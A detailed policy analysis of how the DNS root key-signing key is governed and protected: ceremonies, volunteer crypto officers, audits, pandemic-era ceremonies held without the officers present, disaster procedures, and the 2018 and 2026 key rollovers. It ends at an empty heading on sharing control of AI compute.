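This is a reasonable way to find out about a lost card, but a weak defence against a dishonest holder, who could edit the phrase into an old picture. A short video call in which the holder turned the bag over would be harder to fake and would take little effort. Neither method would reveal that someone had copied the card without damaging the bag.

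IANA's web page attributes the yearly inventory to the DPS, but the 2025 edition doesn't mention an inventory. The rule may now be in one of PTI's other documents. It would be better to put the rule back in the DPS, where PTI would have to keep it public.

A picture also can't show whether the chip in a card still works, so IANA may occasionally recall a holder to test the card. If three of the seven chips failed between tests, the remaining cards could not rebuild the storage master key. The present cards date only from April 2024, so this is not urgent. Crypto officers' cards are tested more often because the officers use them at ceremonies, where everyone in the room would notice a faulty one.

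### Who writes the rules?

A committee called the Policy Management Authority approves PTI's rules for the KSK. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) gives a vote to the committee's chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments, or their representatives. A decision needs 75% of the votes, or six out of eight. The six ICANN departments can therefore approve a change without PTI or the chair, although a single vote against it forces further discussion first.

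No crypto officer, recovery key share holder or other outsider has a vote on the committee. Anyone can write to its mailing list, but the chair decides whether the committee will discuss the message. The committee should normally ask for public comment on significant changes to the DPS, but it decides which changes are significant and can skip public comment to prevent a security breach. It also reviews each audit report and plans any remedies. PTI chooses the volunteers too, so the people who run the key have a great deal of influence over those who watch them.

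A clean audit is limited evidence because the audit tests whether practice matches the written rules, according to IANA's document procedure. If the two differ, PTI can correct either one. It could therefore relax a rule, follow the relaxed version and pass.

PTI could take this only so far, because the auditor also applies criteria set by the AICPA, and a rule that let one employee open both safes would be hard to reconcile with them. But those criteria are written for all kinds of organisation, so they don't determine whether three crypto officers are enough, or whether staff should be able to move an HSM without a volunteer present.

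Giving some of the representatives a vote on the committee would help. Even one could force a discussion by voting against a change. Three could veto a change by voting together, because a committee of eleven would need nine votes and the insiders would have only eight. This might slow urgent decisions, but the committee could keep its emergency powers and let the new members review each use afterwards.

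### Could someone use the key in secret?

The three kinds of check would detect different problems:

| Event | Public evidence | Yearly audit | Checks on holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the signing disc | Yes, if a viewer compares the hashes | Probably | No |
| Staff run an extra signing at a ceremony | Yes, if a viewer compares the script, logs and video | Probably | No |
| Staff use an HSM between ceremonies | Only if the bags or seals show it later | Uncertain | No |
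| A holder loses a recovery card | No | Unlikely | Yes, usually within a year |
| A holder copies a card without damaging the bag | No | No | No |

The third event is the most worrying. In the 2022–23 report, ICANN defined the audited system as running from the start of a ceremony to its close. The audit did not cover the controls of Equinix, the company that houses both sites, and ICANN's description left out the sites' systems for controlling physical access. The DPS, by contrast, includes compliance with its physical security rules in the audit. The published report doesn't list the auditor's tests, so outsiders can't tell how closely the auditor examined the records of who entered the rooms between ceremonies.

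ICANN describes badge readers, cameras and alarms that alert management to movement outside ceremony hours. But the alerts go to ICANN's own management, and security measures and audit trails are confidential under the DPS. PTI publishes some footage from outside the main ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 58*, for example, includes a recording of a separate "administrative ceremony". PTI could also let two or three crypto officers inspect the complete entry records in private, to avoid revealing to potential intruders when the rooms are empty.

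The audit firm names "circumvention of controls" as a limit of any such system. Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 5% chance that somebody had secretly used the key by November 2025. If the audits together had a 50% chance of catching this, sixteen clean results would reduce the figure to about 2.6%. If they had only a 10% chance, the figure would be about 4.5%. More audits of the same kind would not reduce it much further, because they would probably miss the same things.

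The best argument in PTI's favor is that outsiders see every stage of a ceremony, and that secretly using the key between ceremonies should leave evidence they would notice at the next one. Conspirators would have to open the sealed bags holding the HSM and three officers' cards, then replace the bags with convincing copies that have the same serial numbers. Crypto officers, the auditor and anyone watching would later see those copies. This is a substantial obstacle, although a problem with a spare HSM, or with the card of an officer who was not due to attend, could take longer to notice.

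The forged signatures could also expose the conspirators. Anyone who kept a copy of a forged key set could check its signature against the public trust anchor and show, without access to PTI's records, that the root's key had signed a ZSK that Verisign had never published. PTI would have no innocent explanation for this. Resolver operators could also look for signatures valid for more than 21 days, which the DPS forbids, but a careful forger would stay within that limit.

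To discover a forgery, someone would still have to keep the forged reply and compare it with the real key set. If one victim in a thousand did so, the chance of discovery would be about 1% for an attack on ten victims, 63% for a thousand and more than 99% for five thousand. Public scrutiny is therefore a good defence against large-scale forgery, but probably not against an attack on a single embassy.

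## What happens when the representatives cannot attend, or refuse?

PTI can sign the root's keys without any of the representatives in the room. It did so twice during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the first of those ceremonies, crypto officers sent their metal keys to California. PTI's rules also let staff drill open the officers' deposit boxes. PTI wrote these rules for officers who can't travel, but staff could use the same methods if officers refused to take part. The officers can therefore delay a signing and draw public attention to it, but they can't physically prevent it.

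### A jammed safe in February 2020

For almost ten years, PTI solved every problem on the day of the ceremony. The first ceremony it had to postpone was Ceremony 40, which was to take place in El Segundo and sign the keys for April to June 2020.

On Tuesday 11 February, the day before the ceremony, staff were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer was retiring the old model. Each old lock had to open one last time. One opened, but the other accepted the combination without pulling back its bolt, according to *Root KSK Management in 2020*, a set of slides by Kim Davies, the head of PTI. Staff couldn't be sure at first that the lock was at fault, because the mechanism is tricky and the controller might have made a mistake. Repeated attempts were also risky because such locks impose longer and longer waits.

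On Wednesday PTI briefed the representatives and postponed the ceremony. In *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), IANA scheduled the repair for Friday and named Culpeper, Virginia, as a possible alternative site. Moving there would have required different representatives, because those who had come to California had no cards in Virginia.

A locksmith started drilling on Friday morning. Drilling is the manufacturer's remedy for this kind of lock failure, according to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), written by one of the officers who waited. The work should have taken a few hours, but it set off the lock's defences against burglars and took about 20 hours over two days. Staff guarded the site in shifts, the technology news site The Register reported.

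Early in the afternoon of Saturday, 15 February, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) announced that the safe was open and the ceremony would start at about 4 p.m. local time. The signing took place that evening, three days late. The participants skipped some optional steps, and APNIC's author finished just in time to catch a flight to Melbourne.

Internet users were never at risk, because Verisign already had signatures that would last into April. But PTI found only three officers who could stay for the extra days, the minimum required. If one of them had gone home, PTI would have had to bring officers back later or change its plans for the next ceremony in Virginia.

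### Four options for April

That next ceremony, the 41st, was due in Culpeper on 23 April. By late March many countries had closed their borders. Davies wrote to a mailing list for DNS operators on 26 March with three options, which Myasoedov (2020) quoted in a reply:

1. Hold the ceremony as planned, with officers from around the world.
2. Choose another date and use only officers based in the United States.
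3. Use the disaster recovery procedure, with about six staff and no officers in the room.

PTI was already concentrating on the third option. To get three officers' smartcards out of their boxes, it would either ask the officers to send their metal keys or drill the boxes open.

ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) show the plan that the board approved on 16 April. It had a fourth option, and it set out who could decide to give up on each of the others:

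| Option | Who would take part in person | Who could move to the next option |
|---|---|---|
| A | The usual people, in Culpeper on 23 April | The head of IANA services, if this looked too uncertain |
| B | Officers and staff based in the United States | ICANN's president, if the ceremony could not take place by 8 May |
| C | Staff from the Los Angeles area, in El Segundo | ICANN's board, if the ceremony could not take place by 19 June |
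| D | Nobody; Verisign would publish an unsigned root zone | – |

Option B had no safety margin because it needed all three of the Culpeper officers who lived in the United States, and only two of them were free on 23 April. In 2010, ICANN had listed only two of the original Culpeper officers under the United States, but by 2020 enough Culpeper officers lived there to activate an HSM without anyone from abroad.

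Option D was a desperate measure in which ICANN would have had to persuade resolver operators worldwide to turn off validation before the existing signatures expired. The last of those signatures ran until 11 July on the normal signing calendar, only 22 days after the deadline for option C. The board expected widespread failures and thought trust in DNSSEC might never recover.

Option C was already favoured over the other two remaining options. The Policy Management Authority had changed the DPS to permit it on 6 April, ten days before the board voted, and Davies told the board it was the likely choice. The facilities had always allowed for ceremonies with staff alone, but Davies admitted afterwards that PTI had not properly defined the conditions that would justify one. PTI therefore defined them during the emergency to which they would apply.

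### "Shatter confidence in TCR model"

Sergey Myasoedov objected to the third option on the mailing list, writing that using the credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence in TCR model". He added in a later message that the representatives were the only source of confidence, and that staff could evidently carry out any operation with the KSK without them.

Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that he hoped trust did not depend solely on the representatives. He pointed to the public recordings and software and the yearly audit. If people thought everything depended on the representatives, he said, PTI had either explained its other controls badly or needed to do more.

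The recordings and hashes don't depend on an officer being present, but they show much less about the time between ceremonies, when a staff member with three officers' cards would face one fewer obstacle.

Warren Kumari pointed out in an exchange with Harold (2020) that even if staff drilled the boxes on camera and everyone agreed that the ceremony had gone perfectly, PTI's staff would hold the keys to the new locks. They could put numbered seals over the locks, but the same people would sign the seals and hold the keys. Kumari did not expect PTI to cheat, but he wanted to find any simple precaution that everyone might later regret having missed.

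In the same discussion, just after another participant confirmed that the PIN was not secret, Kisteleki (2020) observed that an officer's key was in effect "optional". He thought nobody could prove that staff had not misused the cards after such a ceremony, although he was willing to trust them in the circumstances. Erwin Lansing thought the problem was largely one of appearances, and would have preferred to avoid drilling for that reason alone.

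A partial answer to Kumari's question would be for an independent party, such as the audit firm or Verisign, to keep the new keys until the officers could collect them. PTI's staff would still hold the guard key, so nobody could open a box alone. PTI's current procedure requires staff to distribute new box keys once enough officers can attend again, but it does not specify who holds the keys until then.

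Bob Harold asked whether three officers might be willing to come if PTI protected them well enough. Davies answered that some participants had withdrawn for personal reasons, some had withdrawn because of government or company restrictions, and others could not get flights. Moonesamy (2020), the officer from Mauritius, had agreed to attend that year's mid-year ceremony if travel was possible, but his country had suspended flights.

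### Keys in the post

PTI chose option C but did not drill any boxes. It moved the ceremony to El Segundo, near its staff, and kept the date of 23 April. Each officer's box is tied to one site, so PTI needed keys from the California officers instead of the Virginia ones. Four of the seven agreed to send theirs, one more than the minimum.

The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed* describes what was to happen to the keys:

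1. Each officer wrapped the deposit box key in opaque material, sealed it in a tamper-evident bag and sent it to California.
2. The bags stayed sealed until the ceremony, so that the officers could see on the video that their keys had arrived in the same condition.
3. Staff used the keys to open the four boxes.
4. At the end they wrapped the keys again and gave them to four members of staff, each of whom arranged a separate courier back to the owner.

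The opaque wrapping presumably kept anyone who handled a bag from seeing the shape of the key and copying it. Sending the keys was also better than drilling because the locks and their owners stayed the same, so staff had no new keys to keep and most of Kumari's problem disappeared. The officers still had to trust that nobody had copied a key during the hours it was out of its bag, but cameras covered the room it was in.

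Seven people, all PTI or ICANN staff, were in the facility, wearing protective equipment. The officers and others who would normally have had a trusted role joined a private video call, where they could ask questions or object. The outside auditor also watched remotely, and anyone else could follow the public broadcast.

Attending by video call was a reasonable substitute for the officers' work as witnesses, since they could still compare hashes and notice a departure from the script. It was much weaker as a way to control the cards, because remote officers could not refuse to hand over a card and could only protest while a member of staff put it into the HSM.

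IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists three signing runs, one for each quarter from July 2020 to March 2021. The third began less than 13 minutes after the first. PTI had planned to sign two quarters at once and added the third after consulting the representatives. PTI left out two tasks that could wait, replacing two representatives and introducing a new HSM.

Signing nine months of keys in advance meant that nobody would have to travel again in 2020, but it created two new risks. The first was that PTI had to keep the later signatures secret until Verisign needed them. PTI's cryptographic key manager, Pavez, handed over the last set only on 16 November, almost seven months after the ceremony (Pavez, 2020). The second was that the officers could no longer exert pressure by refusing to take part. If one of them had discovered a serious problem in May, the root zone could still have run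 on existing signatures until April 2021.

### The second ceremony without volunteers

The pandemic lasted longer than PTI had hoped, so in December 2020 the board extended the plan through 2021. According to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), feedback after ceremony 41 was "universally positive" about the new format having kept the community's trust. This is ICANN's own summary of comments about itself, but the fears raised in March seem to have faded once PTI had shown that it would not need to drill.

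Ceremony 42 took place in El Segundo on 11 February 2021, again to sign keys for three calendar quarters. *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (Pavez, 2020) announced a plan for seven local staff to attend in person. PTI gave Verisign the first set of signatures six days later and the last in August, according to *SKR 2021-Q4 has been Transmitted to the RZ Maintainer* (Pavez, 2021). Two ceremonies in El Segundo therefore covered the 18 months from July 2020 to December 2021. Normal face-to-face ceremonies resumed in 2022, according to slides from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators.

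Davies wondered in June 2020 whether the whole model still made sense. Spreading trusted people around the world makes collusion harder, but he called it "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a pandemic. He suggested that PTI might build more sites, let officers serve at either existing site, or share control electronically instead of physically. Six years later, the two sites and the metal keys are still in use.

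### Three kinds of disaster

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) gives PTI's current rules for such events and covers three cases. In a signing disaster, PTI cannot produce new signatures at either site before the old ones expire. In a compromise, someone has stolen the private half of the KSK or worked it out mathematically. In a loss, every HSM has failed, so nobody can use the key.

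| Case | Enough volunteers can attend | Too few volunteers can attend | Neither site is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signing possible | PTI holds a ceremony as usual | PTI waits if it has time; otherwise officers send their keys or staff drill the boxes | Staff create a temporary KSK elsewhere |
| Key compromised | Staff destroy the old KSK if possible and create a new one | The same, after drilling if necessary, with a temporary KSK | Staff create a temporary KSK elsewhere |
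| Key lost | Recovery holders help to rebuild the KSK from a backup | Staff create a temporary KSK in a new HSM | Staff create a temporary KSK elsewhere |

In every case, staff must tell the crypto officers that a ceremony is coming, film it and produce signed statements about it. PTI doesn't need the officers' agreement to go ahead.

Drilling three boxes is far less disruptive than creating a temporary KSK. Once the boxes are drilled, staff can use the existing KSK, and resolvers accept the new signatures as usual. A temporary KSK cannot be used for validation until resolver operators install its public half as a trust anchor.

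The deadlines leave just enough time for the worse choice, publishing an interim trust anchor. If PTI discovers at a ceremony on the last permitted day that the KSK is lost, Verisign has signatures for at least 33 more days. PTI has two days to publish the interim anchor, which leaves at least 31 days for the minimum 30 days' notice it must give resolver operators.

In a long emergency, such as the pandemic, the procedure also allows PTI to sign for extra quarters in advance if it expects trouble holding later ceremonies. ICANN's DPS requires Verisign's consent for this and approval from the executive management of both organisations.

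### Who has to agree to an exception?

Drilling the boxes does not by itself satisfy the ordinary rules. IANA's key management policy requires three crypto officers to be present while an HSM is active, and all work with the KSK to take place inside the two facilities. Staff would break the first rule by activating an HSM alone, and the second by making a temporary KSK in an office.

The DPS solves this with a clause on "variances", meaning departures from its normal controls. Once a disaster is declared, the clause allows variances "limited in scope to those necessary for the successful conduct of key signing operations". PTI must document and communicate them, and keep a proper record of who has handled the sensitive materials.

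The clause requires only the consent of PTI's own management. It gives the representatives, the auditor and ICANN's board no say, and it gives Verisign one only if PTI wants to sign for extra quarters. In 2020 PTI consulted all of them and obtained a board vote, but a future management could do much less and still comply with the clause.

Declaring a disaster is also an internal decision. IANA's emergency rollover plan lists the unavailability of crypto officers or recovery key share holders as an example of a medium-level incident, one step below the loss or theft of the key. The Policy Management Authority decides which plan to use, and the representatives have no vote in that decision.

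### Do the representatives have a veto?

They have one under the ordinary rules, but PTI can set those rules aside. At a normal ceremony, five of a site's seven crypto officers can prevent activation by staying away. In practice PTI would have several ways around them:

- It could hold the ceremony at the other site, with the seven officers there.
- It could appoint replacements from the pool of backups, an idea on Davies's list in 2020.
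- It could declare a disaster and drill three boxes.

The third method always works as long as staff can enter a site. The key management policy requires PTI to keep everything needed to activate an HSM inside each facility, so an officer who refuses to travel withholds only the key to a safe deposit box. According to Davies, staff had drilled open two boxes before 2020, after the officers who used them resigned.

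None of the rules mentions refusal. It may not count as a signing disaster, because the definition covers only "unforeseen events beyond the control" of PTI. If the officers stayed away to protest against an American law, PTI could reasonably argue that the boycott was beyond its control. If they were protesting against one of PTI's own decisions, PTI could end the boycott by reversing that decision. But PTI and ICANN would interpret the definition themselves. IANA's 2022 key management procedure is broader, requiring staff to force a box open whenever the officer's key is "unavailable", for any reason.

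A refusal would still have some effect. If the officers at both sites had refused to take part in August 2026, PTI would have had 59 days before the last signature expired. It would have had to explain to network operators why volunteers it had chosen for their good judgement had refused, and then drill open the safe deposit boxes on camera. If the officers were right about a serious problem, they could achieve a lot by publicizing it during those eight weeks.

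Unlike crypto officers, recovery key share holders keep their cards in bank safe deposit boxes or similar places outside PTI's control, so PTI cannot drill to get them. If three of the seven refuse to help, PTI cannot rebuild the KSK from its backup. But PTI needs them only if the HSMs have failed, and even then it can create a new KSK without them. Their refusal would be rarer than a crypto officer's but more disruptive, because the usual automatic update requires a signature from the old key, and without it every resolver operator would have to install a new trust anchor by hand.

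PTI's newer HSMs may have weakened even this, because five crypto officers can now rebuild the domain key in place of the recovery holders, and the officers' cards are in PTI's safes. Staff willing to drill open five boxes at one site might therefore be able to restore a backup without any crypto officers or recovery holders, although the disaster procedure still describes using the recovery holders' credentials.

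The sites' landlord or a government could keep the staff away from every working copy of the KSK, which the volunteer officers cannot do. In 2020 ICANN worried that Equinix, the company that houses both sites, might close them, or that a government might ban gatherings or travel. IANA needed a special waiver to enter the El Segundo building.

There is no public record of a representative refusing to take part on principle. The closest case is the group of participants who withdrew in March 2020 for personal reasons or because of restrictions, and nothing suggests any were protesting. A quiet refusal would be hard to recognise, however, because PTI asks officers in advance which dates suit them, and an officer with doubts could claim to be busy.

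### Should they have a real one?

The best reason for letting PTI go ahead without the representatives is the harm a successful veto would do. ICANN's board expected domain names to stop resolving around the world in July 2020 if nobody signed. A real veto would let five people at each site, or anyone able to threaten them, cause that failure. It would protect very little in return, because the officers have no say over the rest of the root zone.

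Drilling also fits the purpose of the design as Davies explains it. PTI wants to prevent all unauthorised access, but mainly undetected access, because it can replace a KSK that it knows somebody has misused. Drilling by a locksmith on a live broadcast is very easy to detect. If PTI had no right to drill, it would probably create a temporary KSK so that it could still sign, which would cause resolver operators much more trouble.

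This last argument can also support the other side. A temporary KSK needs the consent of resolver operators, because they have to install it. If staff drill the boxes instead, they can use a key that resolvers already trust, and nobody outside has to agree. An operator in Brazil who installed the trust anchor because independent people helped to control it therefore has a weaker safeguard than "three of seven" implies.

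The power to drill matters most when something puts pressure on all the staff at once. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of such pressure, volunteers who resisted it cut the risk of misuse at one site from 10,000 in a million to 38 in a million. That calculation assumes staff cannot get the cards without the officers. If a court ordered PTI's employees to drill the boxes and they obeyed, the risk would return to 10,000 in a million. The only protection the volunteers could then offer would be publicity, and a secret order would remove that too.

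The pandemic did not show that PTI needs the power to drill open the safe deposit boxes. Couriers kept operating when flights stopped, and four officers cooperated by sending their box keys. Even if the officers had kept their smartcards in their own banks, as the recovery holders do, they could have sent the cards instead, though with a greater risk of theft on the way. PTI would have had to drill only if officers had been unreachable or unwilling.

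For the root key, the case for letting PTI go ahead is still stronger. Missing signatures would certainly harm many people, and the veto would prevent only some kinds of misuse. But the rules should treat an officer who can't come differently from one who won't. If enough officers to block a ceremony objected, PTI could be required to publish their reasons and wait until 33 days before the last signature expired. That would leave time to introduce a new trust anchor if the drilling went wrong. In August 2026 this would have given the officers 26 days to make their case in public.

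## How is the root key itself replaced, and who has to accept the new one?

PTI can generate a new KSK in an afternoon, but replacing the old one, called a rollover, takes years because PTI can't install the new key on other operators' resolvers. A rollover works only if thousands of independent resolver operators, and the makers of their software, accept the new key. PTI has replaced the key twice, in October 2018 and October 2026.

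### From the old key to the new one

A rollover has four steps. Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* give the dates for the current one:

1. PTI generates the new key. It created KSK-2024 on 26 April 2024 and copied it to the California site that July.
2. Verisign publishes the public half in advance. KSK-2024 has been in the root's key set since 11 January 2025, but KSK-2017 went on signing that set.
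3. The keys switch. On 11 October 2026, KSK-2024 started to sign the key set and KSK-2017 stopped.
4. PTI revokes the old key. From 11 January 2027, KSK-2017 is due to carry a mark that tells resolvers to stop trusting it. It should leave the root zone on 22 March.

Most resolvers learn the new key during the second step, using the RFC 5011 standard. Because the root has no level above it, the old key has to authenticate the new one. A resolver fetches the key set, checks the signature with the KSK it already trusts, and finds a KSK it doesn't recognize in the set. It then waits at least 30 days. If the new key is still in a correctly signed set after that, the resolver adds it to its trust anchors. If a correctly signed set arrives without the new key during the wait, the resolver starts again.

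The wait protects resolvers if the KSK is stolen. The thief could sign a key set containing a KSK of their own, but a resolver would not adopt that key after one forged reply. The thief would have to keep the genuine key set away from the resolver for a month, and that month also gives PTI time to notice the theft and revoke the stolen key. The wait does not protect resolvers from PTI itself, because a key that PTI's staff had secretly copied would pass the same test as any other new key.

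### Who has to accept a new key?

IANA published KSK-2024 on its website in July 2024 and asked software makers to start distributing it. Arends lists when the main resolver programs first included it:

| Software | First release with KSK-2024 | Uses RFC 5011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound | August 2024 | Yes |
| Knot Resolver | Late 2024 | Yes |
| BIND | January 2025 | Yes |
| PowerDNS Recursor | January 2025 | No |

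None of these software makers works for ICANN, and no law requires them to include its key. According to *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication*, most operators and vendors "have chosen to rely on" IANA's trust anchors.

Most operators, though, make this choice without thinking about it. Unbound accepts the new key automatically under its default settings, but a resolver will reject it if the operator entered the old key by hand years ago and turned off automatic updates. The few groups that write resolver software and choose its default settings therefore hold much of the power to accept or reject a root key.

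A single operator who rejects a key mostly harms their own users. After the switch, a validating resolver that trusts only the old key fails on every name. The operator then has to turn off validation or find a copy of the root zone signed by somebody else. Large operators acting together before a switch would be much harder to ignore. If Google and Cloudflare both announced that they would not trust a new KSK, PTI could hardly go ahead, because the switch would cut off a huge number of users or leave them with unvalidated answers.

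This is a stronger veto than the crypto officers have, because PTI can drill open a deposit box but has no equivalent way to force a new key on someone else's resolver. However, the veto applies only to a change of key. Once resolvers trust a KSK, their operators have no say in what PTI signs with it and can only remove it.

### The postponement of 2017

The first rollover showed that resolver operators can delay PTI without meaning to. PTI had generated KSK-2017 in October 2016 and planned to switch to it a year later. In the months before the switch, some resolvers began to report which trust anchors they had, using a new feature called trust anchor signals. According to Wessels and Arends (2026), the reports were confusing because some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key one day and only the old one the next. On 27 September 2017, two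 weeks before the planned date, IANA announced that the switch would be postponed. ICANN and Verisign spent the extra year contacting software developers and operators who weren't ready, and the switch took place on 11 October 2018. APNIC Labs (2018) quoted ICANN as having heard of only two internet providers with outages at about that time, and as not yet having established whether the rollover caused them. Slides from ESNOG, a group of Spanish network operators, mention visible problems at a medium-sized provider in Ireland.

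### What happened in October 2026?

The second switch took place on schedule. According to JPRS, ICANN announced four days later that it had gone as planned. ICANN also said it had received reports of problems on some systems and was assessing whether the rollover was the cause.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes the first two days of the key change. On Monday morning, the public resolvers of Google and Cloudflare were both validating correctly. Google was still returning a stored key set signed with KSK-2017, because resolvers may keep the set for up to two days. Resolvers without the new key could therefore work at first and fail later. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem on the main mailing list for DNS operators.

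Domain Brief did find two complaints elsewhere. An administrator of Zimbra, a mail server program, wrote that validating servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, which left emails stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware included only the old key, and that lookups failed whenever validation was on. The router's owner is the resolver operator, but can't easily add a key that the manufacturer left out. Turning off validation gets the connection working again, but removes the protection DNSSEC provides.

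The small number of complaints on public forums is good evidence that there was no large outage. Small outages could easily have gone unreported, because someone whose home router stops working is more likely to restart it or buy another than to write to a DNS mailing list.

### Counting the resolvers that were ready

Before the switch, ICANN and Verisign had reassuring but limited data. Wessels and Arends report that about 500 days after KSK-2024 was published, more than 95% of the resolvers that send trust anchor signals had it, a pattern almost identical to that of the first rollover. The figure leaves out resolvers that don't send signals, and it gives a resolver with one user the same weight as one with millions.

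Geoff Huston, the chief scientist of APNIC, has tried to count users instead. The question in Huston (2018), in *Measuring the KSK Roll*, was how many of them a rollover puts at risk. His current method, described by APNIC in May 2026, uses online advertisements that make a viewer's browser look up specially prepared names:

1. The first name has a deliberately invalid signature. If the browser never fetches anything from that site, all the user's resolvers are probably validating.
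2. The next two names ask, in effect, whether the resolver trusts KSK-2017. A resolver that supports the test answers one of them normally and returns an error for the other.
3. Another name asks the same about KSK-2024.

The first test suggested that about 35% of the world's internet users were behind validating resolvers and could not reach badly signed sites. A failed rollover could cut these users off. Users with even one resolver that doesn't validate are much safer, because their computers try that one when the others return errors.

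In Huston's test results for April 2026, more than a year after resolvers should have learned KSK-2024, only about 17% of users behind validating resolvers clearly had resolvers with the new key. When Huston added a second name about KSK-2024 to confirm the answer, that share fell to 12%, while 7% seemed clearly to have resolvers without the key. Most of the other tests gave no usable answer, and some of the answers contradicted each other.

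Huston did not believe that so few resolvers were ready, and blamed the test method. The test relies on an error message that also prompts computers to try another resolver, so the answer may come from a different resolver than the one first asked. Huston concluded that "we just don't know" how many resolvers had learned the key.

If the 7% had been right and nothing had changed since April, about 2.5% of all internet users, well over 100 million people, would have lost access to almost every website within two days of October's switch. Nothing like that happened, so most of the 7% must have been measurement error or resolvers that somebody updated in time. But PTI could only find out conclusively by making the switch, and it had no better measurement tool in 2026 than in 2018.

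Resolvers don't always stop trusting a key when they should, either. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the resolvers sending signals still had the first KSK seven years after its revocation. Anyone who had a copy of that key's private half could still deceive those resolvers, which is a good reason to destroy old keys as well as revoke them. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists the deletion of KSK-2017 for 29 April 2027.

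### A supplier leaves the market

PTI had planned to replace the key every three years, but the pandemic prevented a rollover in 2021. On 2 March 2023 it announced that it would generate a new KSK the following month. Four days later Ultra Intelligence & Communications (2023), which made PTI's HSMs, wrote that it would stop selling that model, the KeyperPLUS, after another year.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that the company had no successor to the Keyper, which could not export a private key to another manufacturer's device. That restriction makes a key harder to steal, but it had also tied the KSK to one company. In an earlier replacement, ICANN had bought a newer Keyper that could import the KSK from the old model, so resolvers were unaffected. This time the new hardware required a new key, which every validating resolver in the world had to accept.

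PTI generated KSK-2023 on the old devices anyway, on 27 April, for use from about 2025 to 2029. It copied the key to the second site in July. By then ICANN (2023) thought it would probably want another key on new hardware, so it decided not to add KSK-2023 to the published trust anchors yet. PTI later abandoned the key, which would have outlived the manufacturer's support for the hardware. Because the key had not been published as a trust anchor, no resolver had to remove it.

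In the meantime PTI bought spare Keypers and put three more into service between November 2023 and February 2024. ICANN chose the Thales Luna USB HSM 7 as the replacement (ICANN, 2024), and PTI generated KSK-2024 on it one day short of a year after generating KSK-2023. PTI can't move KSK-2017 off the Keypers, so it has to maintain both kinds of device until it deletes that key.

The new Luna devices are certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, while the older Keyper met the stricter Level 4. IANA had called the Keyper the only viable device that did. Level 4 requires a device to detect attempts to break into it from any direction and to protect itself against abnormal temperatures and voltages. Level 3 is less demanding on both. The contract under which the US government once supervised ICANN had required Level 4. In March 2024, the Policy Management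 Authority updated the DPS and four other documents for the Luna.

PTI had little choice if no other Level 4 device was suitable, and the locked rooms and cameras still protect the HSMs. But an HSM's own tamper resistance matters most when staff move it without a volunteer present.

Backups have changed too. The Keyper produced an encrypted copy of the KSK that PTI could store separately. A Luna copies its keys to another Thales device that has the same domain key, so the backup is also inside tamper-resistant hardware. This makes the backup harder to attack, but restoring it still depends on equipment from one manufacturer. IANA's list of ceremonies shows that PTI added two units labelled "BHSM", apparently backup HSMs, in November 2025 and February 2026.

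Verisign had used the same Keypers for the ZSK. *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (Wessels, 2025) announced that it would switch to a Thales product on 1 July 2025. This was much easier than moving the KSK because resolvers don't store the ZSK. Both of the root's keys therefore depend on one supplier again. PTI could reduce this risk by generating its next KSK on another company's device and publishing it well in advance. If Thales then left the market, or someone found a serious flaw in its HSMs, resolvers would already trust a key stored on different hardware. PTI would have to manage two sets of equipment and credentials, but it has had to do that since 2024 anyway.

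### From RSA to ECDSA

The next rollover will also change the signature algorithm from RSA, which every root key so far has used, to ECDSA, which has much shorter keys and signatures. All major resolver software supports ECDSA, and it overtook RSA among signed zones worldwide in April 2024, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). IANA plans to generate the new KSK on 30 April 2027.

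For one quarter, Verisign will publish ECDSA signatures in the root zone without the matching keys. If the keys were published first, a resolver that had fetched them might reject stored records that had only RSA signatures. The RSA and ECDSA keys will then appear together for about two years, and PTI will revoke the RSA KSK in 2029.

Under current standards, a zone that publishes both types of key has to sign its records with both, which makes the root's answers longer. If an answer exceeds 1,232 bytes, many resolvers have to ask again over a slower kind of connection. To save space, Verisign will shorten its RSA ZSK from 2,048 to 1,536 bits during the transition. Even then, it expects 1–5% of answers to be too long.

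Four commenters on the plan objected to the shorter key. It lowers the estimated strength from about 112 bits to between 90 and 96. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so the shorter key would take at least 65,000 times less effort to break. ICANN replied that each ZSK is exposed for only about 110 days, which is too short to break it with current technology. This is a reasonable defence, because the signatures that authenticate a ZSK expire soon after Verisign stops using it. ICANN's security committee thought the shorter key advisable but had also asked for an independent estimate of the cost of an attack. ICANN's list of next steps does not include one, and it should commission one before Verisign shortens the key.

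The committee also saw no technical need for a two-year overlap when RFC 5011 requires only 30 days. ICANN kept the two years for resolvers whose operators install keys by hand or wait for a software release. It also refused to base the decision to proceed on trust anchor signals, because after the first rollover they had shown use of the old key falling and then rising again. Huston's results support ICANN's caution about these signals.

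The change will not protect the root against a large quantum computer, which could break both RSA and ECDSA. APNIC considers this less urgent for most DNSSEC keys, which last a year or two at most, but the root KSK stays in use much longer. Quantum-resistant keys and signatures are generally much larger, so switching to them would bring back the problem of long answers.

ICANN received twelve comments on the plan and made no structural changes. It noted a lack of responses from resolver operators and software makers, and promised to ask them directly. It will also publish criteria for delaying a step, and software they can use to test the transition.

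## What would a key to AI compute control, and who has proposed sharing it?

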